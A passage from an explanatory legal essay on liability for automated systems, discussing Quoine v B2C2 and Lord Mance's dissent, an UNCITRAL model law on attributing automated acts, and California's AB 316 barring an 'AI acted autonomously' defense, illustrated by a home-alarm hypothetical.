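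Lord Mance's question resembles the one in *Katko*, because both depend on imagining that someone was there to see what happened. The majority's question is about what the person who set up the device had in mind. The majority's approach deals with a real person's knowledge, and it lets traders rely on completed sales, which Quoine's terms described as irreversible. But it also rewards people for not watching, since a human trader who saw the offer and took it might have had to return the money, while a company whose staff had gone home could keep its claim to it. Lord Mance seems right that automating a sale shouldn't improve the seller's position in this way.

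Boonen was a director of the company that used his program, so the case doesn't settle whose knowledge would count if the programmer and the owner were strangers. If B2C2 had bought the program from another firm, whose engineers knew that the fallback price would be reached only when an exchange broke down, it is unclear whether their knowledge should count against a buyer who didn't know this. The case also doesn't settle what happens when a program learns, since its programmer may never have considered the price.

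### The rules now

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, the parties to a contract can agree on who is treated as having taken an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, it is the person who uses the system to carry out the action. Under this default, when an owner uses a device to order food or sell shares, the order or sale is her own act, no matter who wrote the program.

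Under the model law, the other party also may not rely on an automated act if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that. This is closer to Lord Mance's view than to a rule that every automated sale is final. A court applying it to the trades on Quoine's exchange would still have to decide when B2C2 should have known, and whether it matters that all its staff were asleep at the time.

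California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. That probably includes an alarm that recognises faces with a trained model, but not a motion sensor wired to a telephone.

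Under the law, defendants can't avoid liability just by claiming that the machine did it by itself, but nobody is automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. They can therefore still use a weaker form of Matthias's argument, that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine did.

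Suppose the alarm's owner lives in California, and her brother breaks his wrist when the police arrest him after the alarm calls them. If he sues both her and the maker, neither can argue in defense that the alarm made its own decision. She may argue that the maker set the threshold far too low without telling her, and the maker may argue that it had instructed her to add a photograph of everyone with a key. The court would then have to divide responsibility according to what each knew and could have changed before the call.
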